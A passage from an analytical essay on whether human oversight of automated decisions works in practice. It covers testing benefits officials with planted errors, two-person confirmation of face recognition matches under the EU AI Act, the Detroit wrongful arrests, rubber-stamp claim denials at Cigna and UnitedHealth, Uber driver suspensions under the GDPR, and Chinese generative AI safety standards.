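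Green's argument is also strong against another reply, that the Act does not rely on the overseer alone because it also regulates data, accuracy and risk management. The Act does set these requirements, but a provider that assesses itself can declare that a weak product conforms, and the presence of an official makes that declaration more convincing.

Removing the official would also have drawbacks. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study thought they were most useful in judging an applicant's particular situation, and a benefits official can telephone a family whose file makes no sense. Green does not propose to remove such people and objects only to making them the main safeguard. The most practical part of his proposal is to gather evidence that the oversight works before relying on it, which a provider could also do under Article 14.

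### Checklist or detection rate

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to produce evidence of compliance. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias. The second is an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set time and researchers measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them accurately.

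A checklist needs few resources and gives the same result whoever fills it in. An empirical test needs people who know how to run experiments, and its results may not apply to another office. The provider may also have to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding an empirical test where the results are unclear. That seems too lenient for a benefits system, because oversight that doesn't work can still clearly pass a checklist. The possible harm would be a better basis for deciding when to run the test.

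Suppose the authority tests its officials with 2,000 proposals, of which 200 contain planted errors:

| | Official overrides | Official accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Correct proposals | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |
| Total | 230 | 1,770 | 2,000 |

The officials caught 140 of 200 errors, a detection rate of 70%. Another set of errors would have given a slightly different figure, so the result needs a margin of error. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual approximation is:

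margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the detection rate and n is the number of planted errors. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 6.4 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 64% and 76%. If the provider had set a threshold of 90%, the officials would clearly have failed. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 900 planted errors.

The officials also overrode 90 of the 1,800 correct proposals (5%, ±1 point). If they corrected every error they caught, wrong awards fell from 200 to 150, of which they missed 60 and introduced 90.

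That improvement depends on how often the system is wrong. In the test, 10% of proposals were wrong. Suppose 2% are wrong in actual use, or 40 in every 2,000, and the officials perform as they did in the test. They catch 28 errors and miss 12, but they also wrongly change 98 of the 1,960 correct proposals. The families then receive 110 wrong awards instead of 40. At these rates, the officials reduce the number of wrong awards only if the system is wrong in more than about 6.7% of cases.

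A count of errors does not measure harm. The 28 errors they catch might be refusals that would have left families without food, while the 98 they introduce might be overpayments of €20. The authority should therefore record the size and direction of each error. An overall catch rate of 70% could mean catching 85 of 100 proposals that were too high but only 55 of 100 that were too low.

The margin of error also assumes that the 200 results are independent. If ten officials with very different skills each saw 20 of the errors, the real uncertainty would be larger.

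Researchers and planners often skip this measurement. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation for the main US food assistance programme, assumes that human review corrects 80% of the real errors it examines. The simulation does not test that figure, which partly determines its estimated savings. The Parliament Magazine published a call for mandatory tests of human oversight while the AI Act was still a proposal, but Article 14 does not explicitly require them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies' own work and proposes measuring the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers.

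### Planted errors in live work

Officials who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, and they may become suspicious if the mistakes come early. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment that avoided this problem. 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, far more than a good product would get wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

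Airport security deals with both problems by planting fake threats in live work. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds or misses the threat, the software reveals that it was artificial. The airport can then calculate a detection rate for ordinary shifts, and screeners get practice with threats they would otherwise almost never see.

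This contradicts AESIA's advice to keep deliberate mistakes out of the live system. The airport method is safe because the false image disappears at once and the screener can then examine the real bag. A benefits authority could add invented families to the real queue with similar protection if its software blocked any payment to them and revealed the test as soon as the official decided. The authority should not alter the proposals for real families, because if the reveal failed, a family would receive the wrong amount. The log would have to label the invented cases so that they don't distort the system's accuracy figures.

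The comparison is limited because a planted gun is visible in the image, whereas some benefits errors, such as income that an applicant never disclosed, leave no trace in the file. Planted cases test only whether officials catch the kinds of error that someone anticipated and could put in a file.

Results from invented cases are also a weak basis for judging individuals. If 20 officials each receive ten invented cases a month, the authority has 200 results and a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points for the office as a whole. An official who catches seven of ten has a margin of about 28 points, so her result is compatible with both excellent and very poor work. Even after a year and 120 cases, her margin is about 8 points. The authority should therefore not use the monthly figure to decide whom to discipline, though it can use it to judge whether its officials have too many cases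 or the screen needs redesigning.

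## Confirmation of face recognition matches by two people

For most high-risk systems, the AI Act lets the provider and deployer decide how many people oversee the system and how. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition that picks people out of a crowd. Under Article 14(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a deployer may not act on an identification until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The July 2026 amendment left this rule unchanged.

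The duty combines a guardrail, human oversight and audit logging. The software has to block any action until two people have reviewed the match, and it has to log who they were.

### The rule and its exception

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17* describes remote biometric identification as identifying people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. This would include a camera that compares football fans with a list of banned visitors, but not a passport gate, which only checks whether a traveller matches her own passport.

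Police, migration, border and asylum uses are exempt from the two-person rule only where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate, so a police force can't exempt itself. In software, the number of confirmations could be a setting that defaults to two. An administrator who lowers it would have to enter the law that allows this, and the system would log the change.

The article doesn't define "separately". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The recital adds that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically logging the separate verifications could be enough. On the loosest reading, two colleagues could sit together and each confirm the match after one has told the other it is correct. A careful provider would specify that neither reviewer can learn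 the other's verdict before giving their own.

Under Article 12(3) of the EU AI Act, these systems must be able to log four things. The example is an invented stadium that may lawfully check visitors against a list of banned fans.

| Minimum log content | Stadium example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | 4 March 2028, 14:00 to 17:10 | The time of each match |
| Reference database | Banned fans, version 31 | The entry that matched |
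| Input data that led to a match | Face image from gate 4 | Banned fans whom the system missed |
| People involved in verification | Reviewers R-07 and R-12 | Their verdicts, and whether either saw the other's |

CEN's draft logging standard has a clause on each of these four items. It defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people, so a camera that runs all afternoon has one start time and one end time, however many faces it matches. A provider that logs only the legal minimum could name the two reviewers but could not prove that they worked separately, or even that both confirmed the match.

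AESIA's example log for a work attendance system adds fields for the person identified, the confidence level, the camera, the location and the two or more people who verified the result. If 300 employees each clock in and out by face once a day, two reviewers would make 1,200 checks in total, or two hours of work at six seconds per check. The example may not need two-person verification, since an employee who stops in front of a camera to clock in is actively involved.

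### From camera match to permitted action

CEN's draft oversight standard has separate clauses on technically preventing unreviewed identifications, on the review process and interface, and on keeping reviewers independent. Two more cover documentation and the reviewers' competence. The stadium could implement them with the following states, whose details are illustrative:

| State | What the software holds | What it allows |
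|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Camera image, list photo, score, time, list version | Nothing at the gate |
| Under review | Two different reviewers' codes and a deadline | Each reviewer can answer once: "same", "different" or "not sure" |
| One answer received | The first answer, hidden from the other reviewer | The other reviewer can still answer |
| Confirmed | Two "same" answers, with times | A steward receives an alert and may stop the visitor |
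| Rejected or expired | Any other answer, or a missed deadline | Nothing at the gate |
| Closed | What the steward did and what the visitor's identity document showed | Later analysis |

An engineer can test the block by trying to send the steward an alert from every state except "confirmed". The test has to cover every route out of the system, including phone notifications, data exports and connections to other software. The engineer can also try to confirm a match twice from one account. This second test will not detect one person using two accounts, so the stadium should link each account to a staff record.

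### How well people catch false matches

All of this assumes that the reviewers can tell when the software is wrong. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained volunteers on mistakes made by four commercial algorithms. Such an algorithm gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. Each volunteer saw nine pairs of different people whom one algorithm would have matched, and three pairs that showed the same person. They did not see the algorithm's verdicts.

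The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest range of thresholds and 21% of those from the strictest. A strict threshold removes the easy mistakes, so the two faces in each remaining false match look very alike. The volunteers accepted only 67% of the true matches.

Strict settings make reviewers less useful, and Edakoth and colleagues warn that this increases the risk where people rely on human review. But the total number of errors should still fall steeply. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of different people. If the threshold lets through one in 1,000, there are 1,000 false matches. About 900 of these fall in the loosest range, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them let through about 77. If the threshold lets through one in 100,000, there are ten false matches, and reviewers who accept 21% let through about two.

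The choice of algorithm may also matter. In the strictest range, the published figures imply that volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from the two best algorithms and 29% from the worst, although all four algorithms had similar accuracy on their own. But each algorithm supplied only three false pairs in that range, so one pair of people who look very alike could explain much of the difference. A provider would need many more pairs before choosing an algorithm on this basis.

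Experience is a poor guide to how well someone matches faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photos with the people in front of them and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photos. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their length of experience or training. Searching a large database makes the task harder, because the software returns a list of the people who look most like the target. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), people checking such lists made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the software daily did no better than students.

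Specialist facial examiners, who learn to compare features one by one, outperform novices. But training certificates and years of service are poor predictors of a reviewer's accuracy, so the stadium should select its reviewers with a face-matching test.

### How a displayed verdict changes the answer

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed students pairs of faces labelled on screen as "same", "different" or "unresolved". In their second experiment, they told 30 students that most labels were right but some were wrong, and asked them to check each pair carefully.

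| Label on a pair of different people | Students who wrongly accepted the pair |
|---|---|
| "Different" | 30% |
| "Unresolved" | 31% |
| "Same" | 52% |

Each student saw only three pairs of different people labeled "same", so the 52% is imprecise. In another experiment, Fysh and Bindemann told students to ignore the labels, but the labels still affected their answers.

A colleague's verdict seems to have the same effect as a computer's. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had 376 volunteers judge pairs of faces. One group saw a prior verdict credited to a person, another saw one credited to a computer, and a third saw none. Volunteers reported more trust in computers than in people, but both sources influenced them equally. The verdict moved their answers by a full step on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were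 different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. It did not make them worse at telling faces apart, but they needed less resemblance before they said "same". Telling reviewers to pay more attention may therefore not help.

People who decide before seeing the machine's verdict can still be misled by it if they can change their answer afterwards. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again. The system's help improved their average accuracy, but they still did worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, their second answers were less accurate than their first. The stadium's software should therefore lock each reviewer's first answer.

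### How much a second reviewer adds

If each reviewer accepts 30% of false matches, the first stops 70 out of 100. A second reviewer whose errors are independent of the first's stops another 21, so both accept 9. If the second reviewer mostly follows the first and accepts 80% of the matches the first accepted, the second stops only 6 and both accept 24.

The second reviewer also rejects some true matches. The next table uses the volunteers' 67% acceptance rate in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment. It also assumes that a second reviewer who follows the first accepts 90% of the true matches that the first accepted.

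| Rule for acting | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer says "same" | 30% | 67% |
| Two independent reviewers both do | 9% | 45% |
| Both do, but the second mostly follows the first | 24% | 60% |
| Two of three independent reviewers do | 22% | 75% |

With two independent reviewers, the stadium would miss more than half of the banned fans its software had correctly found. To catch more of them, it could add a third reviewer whenever the first two disagree, which would seem to satisfy the words "at least two" but would more than double the share of false matches that lead to action. The provider should report both columns to the deployer, who has to decide whether stopping innocent visitors is worse than admitting banned ones.

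Hiding the first reviewer's verdict does not keep the second reviewer independent if the software forwards only confirmed matches, because the second reviewer will soon realise that every case has already had a "yes". The software should instead send each match to both people at once, which also shortens the visitor's wait.

The software's result is harder to hide. Reviewers know that the software matched every pair they see, even if the screen shows no score or green label. The stadium could mix in pairs that the software classified as different people, so that reviewers could no longer infer the result from a pair's presence in the queue. If these made up half of the queue, however, the reviewers would have twice as much work.

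Two people can also make the same mistake without influencing each other, because some strangers look alike to almost everyone. Suppose 20 of 100 false matches are near-doubles, which each reviewer accepts 90% of the time, and each reviewer accepts 15% of the other 80. Each reviewer still accepts 30 in total:

20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.15 = 18 + 12 = 30

But the number that both accept is:

20 × 0.9² + 80 × 0.15² = 16.2 + 1.8 = 18

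Both reviewers therefore accept 18% of the false matches, twice the 9% that the simple calculation gives, even though neither has seen the other's answer. The provider can detect this by giving both reviewers the same planted false matches. If the second reviewer accepts 30% of them overall but 60% of those that the first accepted, their errors are linked. Adding reviewers who look at the same two photos will do little to catch near-doubles. The stadium needs a different kind of evidence, which the steward can get by asking for an identity document before refusing entry.

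### Wrongful arrests in Detroit

A second check can fail when it depends on the same resemblance as the first, as two arrests in Detroit show. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams at his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Face recognition software had compared a blurred still from the shop's security video with a photo database and returned his old driving licence photo as a possible match. The police put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams, and the police held him for about 30 hours.

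In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Face recognition software had matched her to a woman in a video, and the victim then picked her photo from a line-up. Asking about the suspect's build could have cleared her.

A line-up does not provide fully separate confirmation of a face recognition match, even though a new person makes the choice, because the software has already searched a large database for someone who resembles the suspect. If it returns the wrong person, that person will probably still look more like the suspect than the other five people in the line-up do, and even an honest witness may choose them.

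Williams sued, and the June 2024 settlement of *Williams v. City of Detroit* changed the rules for the city's police:

- They may not arrest anyone solely on the basis of a face recognition result, or of a line-up that directly follows one.
- Before they put a person found by face recognition in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
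- The department must audit cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

An engineer could build the second rule into case management software by blocking the line-up request until an investigator has attached independent evidence, such as phone location data. The software can check that a file is attached, but a supervisor has to judge whether the evidence is independent. Otherwise, an investigator could attach a note that the suspect "resembles the man in the video", which only repeats the match.

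### Police use under the AI Act

The EU restricts when police may use this technology as well as how they confirm its results. The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 (European Commission, 2025). They include a ban on police use of live face recognition in public places, unless it is strictly necessary for a listed purpose, such as the targeted search for specific abduction victims (Mishcon de Reya). Police may still search recorded footage, but these searches should be strictly necessary and targeted at particular people, places and times (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 95*).

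If national law exempts the police from the two-person rule, the rule no longer protects people when a false match can lead to their arrest. The case for an exemption is strongest when a delay could lead to a death, as in the search for an abducted child. It is much weaker for a theft more than a year earlier, as in Williams's case.

Exempted police still could not base a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output, under Article 5(3) of the Act for live footage and Article 26(10) for recorded footage. The Detroit police could have argued that they met such a test, since they had a witness's choice from a line-up as well as the software's match. The Detroit settlement rules out that argument by naming line-ups explicitly, whereas the two EU articles do not specify what counts as enough additional evidence.

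## Human review of insurance denials and driver dismissals

A ban on decisions based "solely" on a system's output, like the one in the AI Act's rules for police, does not specify how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. Lawsuits against US health insurers and European cases against ride-hailing companies depend on this question. In each dispute, the company says its staff reviewed the software's proposals, while its opponents say the staff merely signed them or did nothing.

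### How PxDx worked

Many US states require a doctor to review an insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, handled this for cheap tests and treatments. They relied on internal documents and interviews with former staff. The system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), worked roughly like this:

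1. Cigna drew up a list of procedures and the diagnoses for which it would pay for each one.
2. When a claim arrived, after the treatment, software compared the procedure with the diagnosis.
3. If the pair was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial.
4. The marked claims went in batches to medical directors, the doctors Cigna employs to review claims.
5. A medical director signed the whole batch electronically without opening a patient's file. The patient then received a letter with that doctor's signature.

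A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and said that 50 claims took ten seconds. Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and one doctor denied 121,000 of them. Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

The next table compares that pace with an assumed review time of five minutes per claim, which would allow only a quick look at the patient's record. A full-time doctor works about 320 hours in two months.

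| | At 1.2 seconds | At five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 claims | 100 hours | 25,000 hours |
| Full-time doctors needed for them | 0.3 | 78 |
| One director's 121,000 claims | 40 hours | 10,083 hours |

Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process, in which a nurse screens the claim before a doctor reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Cigna had therefore simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which is less than a full review would have cost. The duty to involve a doctor had protected patients partly because a doctor's time is expensive. PxDx still involved a doctor, but it removed that protection by making denials cheaper.

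One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a doctor, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. The test had found a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

### Cigna's answer and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that the reviews happen after treatment and so never deny anyone care, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. In its court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether certain services were medically necessary. Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm matters little for human review, since a simple list can replace a doctor's judgement as completely as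 a neural network can.

The former executive who developed PxDx told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that checking each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. This is a reasonable argument for automating checks on billing codes. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, automatically block wrongly coded claims, but ProPublica notes that their system does not reject claims on medical grounds. An insurer's software could likewise handle missing codes automatically and send claims for treatments that look unnecessary to a doctor.

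Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, because the patients themselves alleged that doctors used its algorithm to deny claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects that argument, holding that a plan with this wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

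The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that most of the allegations are true, so it does not establish that Cigna's doctors behaved this way. The judge also dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients could not challenge the use of PxDx because of Cigna's own records. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary.

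The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, states that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the case and that a similar class action was under way in Connecticut. Two of the original patients remained as plaintiffs and planned to ask the court in October to let them represent other patients. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

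### Allegations about nH Predict

Families are suing another insurer, UnitedHealth, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used it in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, leaves that question for later in the case.

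The court dismissed several claims under state law because federal law takes priority, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, under which "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over documents on staff incentives, the work of an internal AI review board, and the tool's purpose, including whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth did not have to produce the source code. The incentives may reveal more than the code about who made the decisions, since a doctor may hesitate to override the tool's forecast if her performance rating depends on following it.

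The order also cites a 2024 report by US Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but UnitedHealth could also have changed its policies or staff in the same period. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over a defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add late, according to the families' *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026).

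### Article 22 and the Amsterdam judgments

Both American cases depend heavily on what the insurers promised their customers. In the EU, by contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a general right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

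A company can avoid most of these requirements by making a person part of the decision. European data protection authorities have therefore issued guidelines on what counts as human involvement. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the person's involvement must be more than symbolic, and that they must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Drivers backed by a British drivers' union took the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to court in Amsterdam. Some of them had lost their Uber accounts over suspected fraud. They asked for the information about automated decisions that Article 15 of the GDPR guarantees, and Uber replied that people had made the decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes Uber's evidence that software had detected possible fraud and two employees of its risk team had then examined the case, following internal protocols.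 A lower court accepted this account in 2021 because the drivers had not disputed it, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021).

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the employees' part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as TaxiPoint reports. An office in Kraków had made the decisions remotely, without hearing the drivers, and Uber had not made clear how qualified the reviewers were. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for drivers whose cases the risk team had decided on the basis of a conversation with them after a temporary block.

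The court wanted evidence of what Uber's reviewers had actually done, even though two reviewers and a written protocol would satisfy many checklists. Uber could have supplied that evidence from a log of the files the reviewers opened, their notes of conversations with drivers and the number of suspected drivers they cleared.

In the three judgments, the court also treated other processes, including the calculation of fraud probability scores and the allocation of rides, as automated decisions. The companies had to disclose the factors behind such decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. However, the court refused one driver's request. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. Eurofound's *Amsterdam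 Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records both rulings.

The court limited this right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises that limit because an algorithm can be decisive even when a person takes the final step. The Austrian data protection authority had read Article 15 more broadly in 2020. The narrow reading also gives companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer, because they owe the driver no explanation of the algorithm if they successfully claim that a person was involved.

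### The 2026 fine against Uber

The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. CNIL, the French regulator, had forwarded the original complaint. Its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) says that Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". This happened between 2018 and 2022.

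Uber will appeal. It says that it never automated permanent removals, that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That figure excludes temporary suspensions, removals for other reasons, and removals in other years.

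The Dutch authority treats blocking a driver's account as a decision in itself, because the driver can't earn anything while the account is blocked. Under that approach, a company that wants to stay outside Article 22 needs a person to approve the suspension before it starts. A common design instead blocks the account first and sends the case to a reviewer afterwards, on the theory that the reviewer makes the real decision. An immediate automatic block may still be justified if a driver seems dangerous, but the company would then have to rely on one of the article's exceptions and provide the required safeguards.

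### Scores that others follow

Sometimes one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A narrower reading would have left the applicant with no way to get an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the credit agency, SCHUFA, would have had no duty to explain it. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet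 Austria, the court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used.

The court set no percentage for "strongly". Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, and a loan officer signs every refusal. The high rate could reflect strong reliance on the score, or the officers might have read every file and found other good reasons for most refusals, since people with low scores often have low incomes too. The bank could check by giving officers some files without the score. If they refuse only 60 of 100 similar applicants, the score accounts for much of the difference. The credit agency can't run this test, so it would need a contract requiring the bank to share the results.

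### How newer laws define real review

Several recent laws describe the reviewer's task in more detail:

| Law | What the person must do | What follows if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | A licensed physician or other competent health professional decides medical necessity after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | The denial is unlawful, because software may not deny, delay or change care on these grounds |
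| California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, with compliance due by January 2027 | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | The business must give notice and access to information and, with exceptions, let people opt out |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with these rules in force since February 2026 | Have "meaningful human involvement" in the decision | The person affected has rights to information, to make representations, to human intervention and to contest the decision |

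California already required a competent physician to make such denials when PxDx was in use, as the patients noted in their complaint against Cigna. SB 1120 adds a list of what the reviewer must consider, which makes signing a batch of denials without reading them much harder to defend. But state insurance law generally does not apply to employers that pay their workers' health costs themselves, even if they hire an insurer to process the claims.

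The UK law is the vaguest of the three. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The government can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The law is more permissive than the EU's Article 22 for decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health data. Companies may generally automate those decisions if they provide the safeguards.

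### From a definition to requirements

The second definition in the table is the easiest to turn into software. California's regulations cover the suspension and termination of contractors, so it could apply to a ride-hailing company that receives fraud alerts about its drivers. The figures in this specification are invented:

| Requirement | Feature | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the file | The reviewer sees the trip records, the route, the driver's reply and the reasons for the alert. The decision buttons work only after she has opened them, and only for one driver at a time | Try to decide with the file unopened, and try to submit two drivers together |
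| Authority to change the outcome | "Clear the driver" takes effect without a manager's approval | Clear a test driver and check that the account stays open |
| Recorded reasons | She names the fact in the file that supports her decision, whichever way she decides | A second person checks 50 reasons a month against the files |
| Workload limit | The software assigns at most 40 cases a day, at ten minutes each | Request a 41st case |

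The definition covers the first two rows directly. It doesn't include written reasons or a daily limit, but a reviewer with 400 cases a day could not analyse "other relevant information", and a company without recorded reasons would struggle to prove that its reviewers had done so. The limit leaves some slack, since 40 cases take six hours and 40 minutes. If fraud alerts double, the company has to hire more reviewers or let cases wait, so it also needs a rule for what happens to drivers while they wait. Automatically suspending them after 48 hours would recreate the problem that led to Uber's fine.

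The last part of the definition, knowing how to interpret the output, requires training and a test with known cases. A reviewer who reads a fraud score of 80 as an 80% chance of fraud may be badly wrong, because the score might only rank drivers against each other.

Reviewers' authority is harder to test than it appears in the table. Even if the button works, reviewers may be discouraged from using it when a supervisor questions everyone who clears more than a few drivers, or when a scorecard like Cigna's rewards speed. An auditor should therefore read the performance targets and interview the reviewers as well as test the software.

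### Measuring whether anyone reviews

**Time per case** gives the quickest warning. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. But an average hides differences between cases. A doctor who signs 990 of 1,000 claims unread and spends two minutes on each of the other ten also averages 1.2 seconds. The log should therefore show the time for each case and which documents the reviewer opened. Long times prove less than short ones, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A compulsory five-minute timer would lengthen the recorded times without ensuring that reviewers read the files.

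A low override rate is as ambiguous here as in the benefits system. Comparing reviewers helps if the software assigns cases to them at random. Suppose nine reviewers each clear about 8% of suspected drivers and the tenth reviewer clears none in 1,000 cases. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so the company should look at how the tenth reviewer works. If all ten clear none, the company learns nothing from the comparison. Setting a target would make the rate unreliable as a measure, because reviewers told to override 5% of proposals can do so without reading a file.

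**Reversals on appeal** reflect a second opinion, but only on the cases that people contest. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 40 of them win. The insurer could report that it reversed only 4% of its denials, while a critic could report that 80% of the appealed denials were wrong. Both figures are correct, but neither is the error rate, because nobody has checked the other 950 denials. The true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

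The same difficulty arises in the lawsuit over nH Predict. The original complaint alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. Even if both numbers are right, nH Predict may not be wrong 90% of the time, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Internal appeals can also miss errors, as they did with the vitamin D test.

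The insurer could narrow the range by drawing a random sample of denials that nobody appealed and paying outside doctors to review them without seeing the original decision. If they find 30 wrong denials in a sample of 200, the error rate among unappealed denials is about 15%, give or take 5 percentage points. At five minutes each, the reviews would take less than 17 hours of a doctor's time.

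## Numerical requirements for content filters in China

China has set several maximum error rates for generative AI, whereas none of the laws on human review sets one. A Chinese national standard specifies how many test questions a provider needs, what share of the answers must pass, and how often the system may refuse a permitted question.

### From the 2023 measures to the national standard

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Much of their wording is as open-ended as the AI Act's. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer based on the standard's May 2024 draft, gives the example of a duty to take "effective measures" to make generated content more accurate and reliable.

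Providers must register a service with the authorities before launch if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to Bit Wise, the filing includes the provider's list of blocked keywords, test questions, and rules for the staff who label training data. The authorities also run their own tests on the model before launch.

Article 17 of the measures requires a security assessment. TC260-003 set the standard for it, according to SESEC, which reports on Chinese standards for European organisations. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards (SAC/TC260) published this technical document in February 2024 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity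 Technology*, 2025). Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, which have to pass the tests, helped to draft the new standard.

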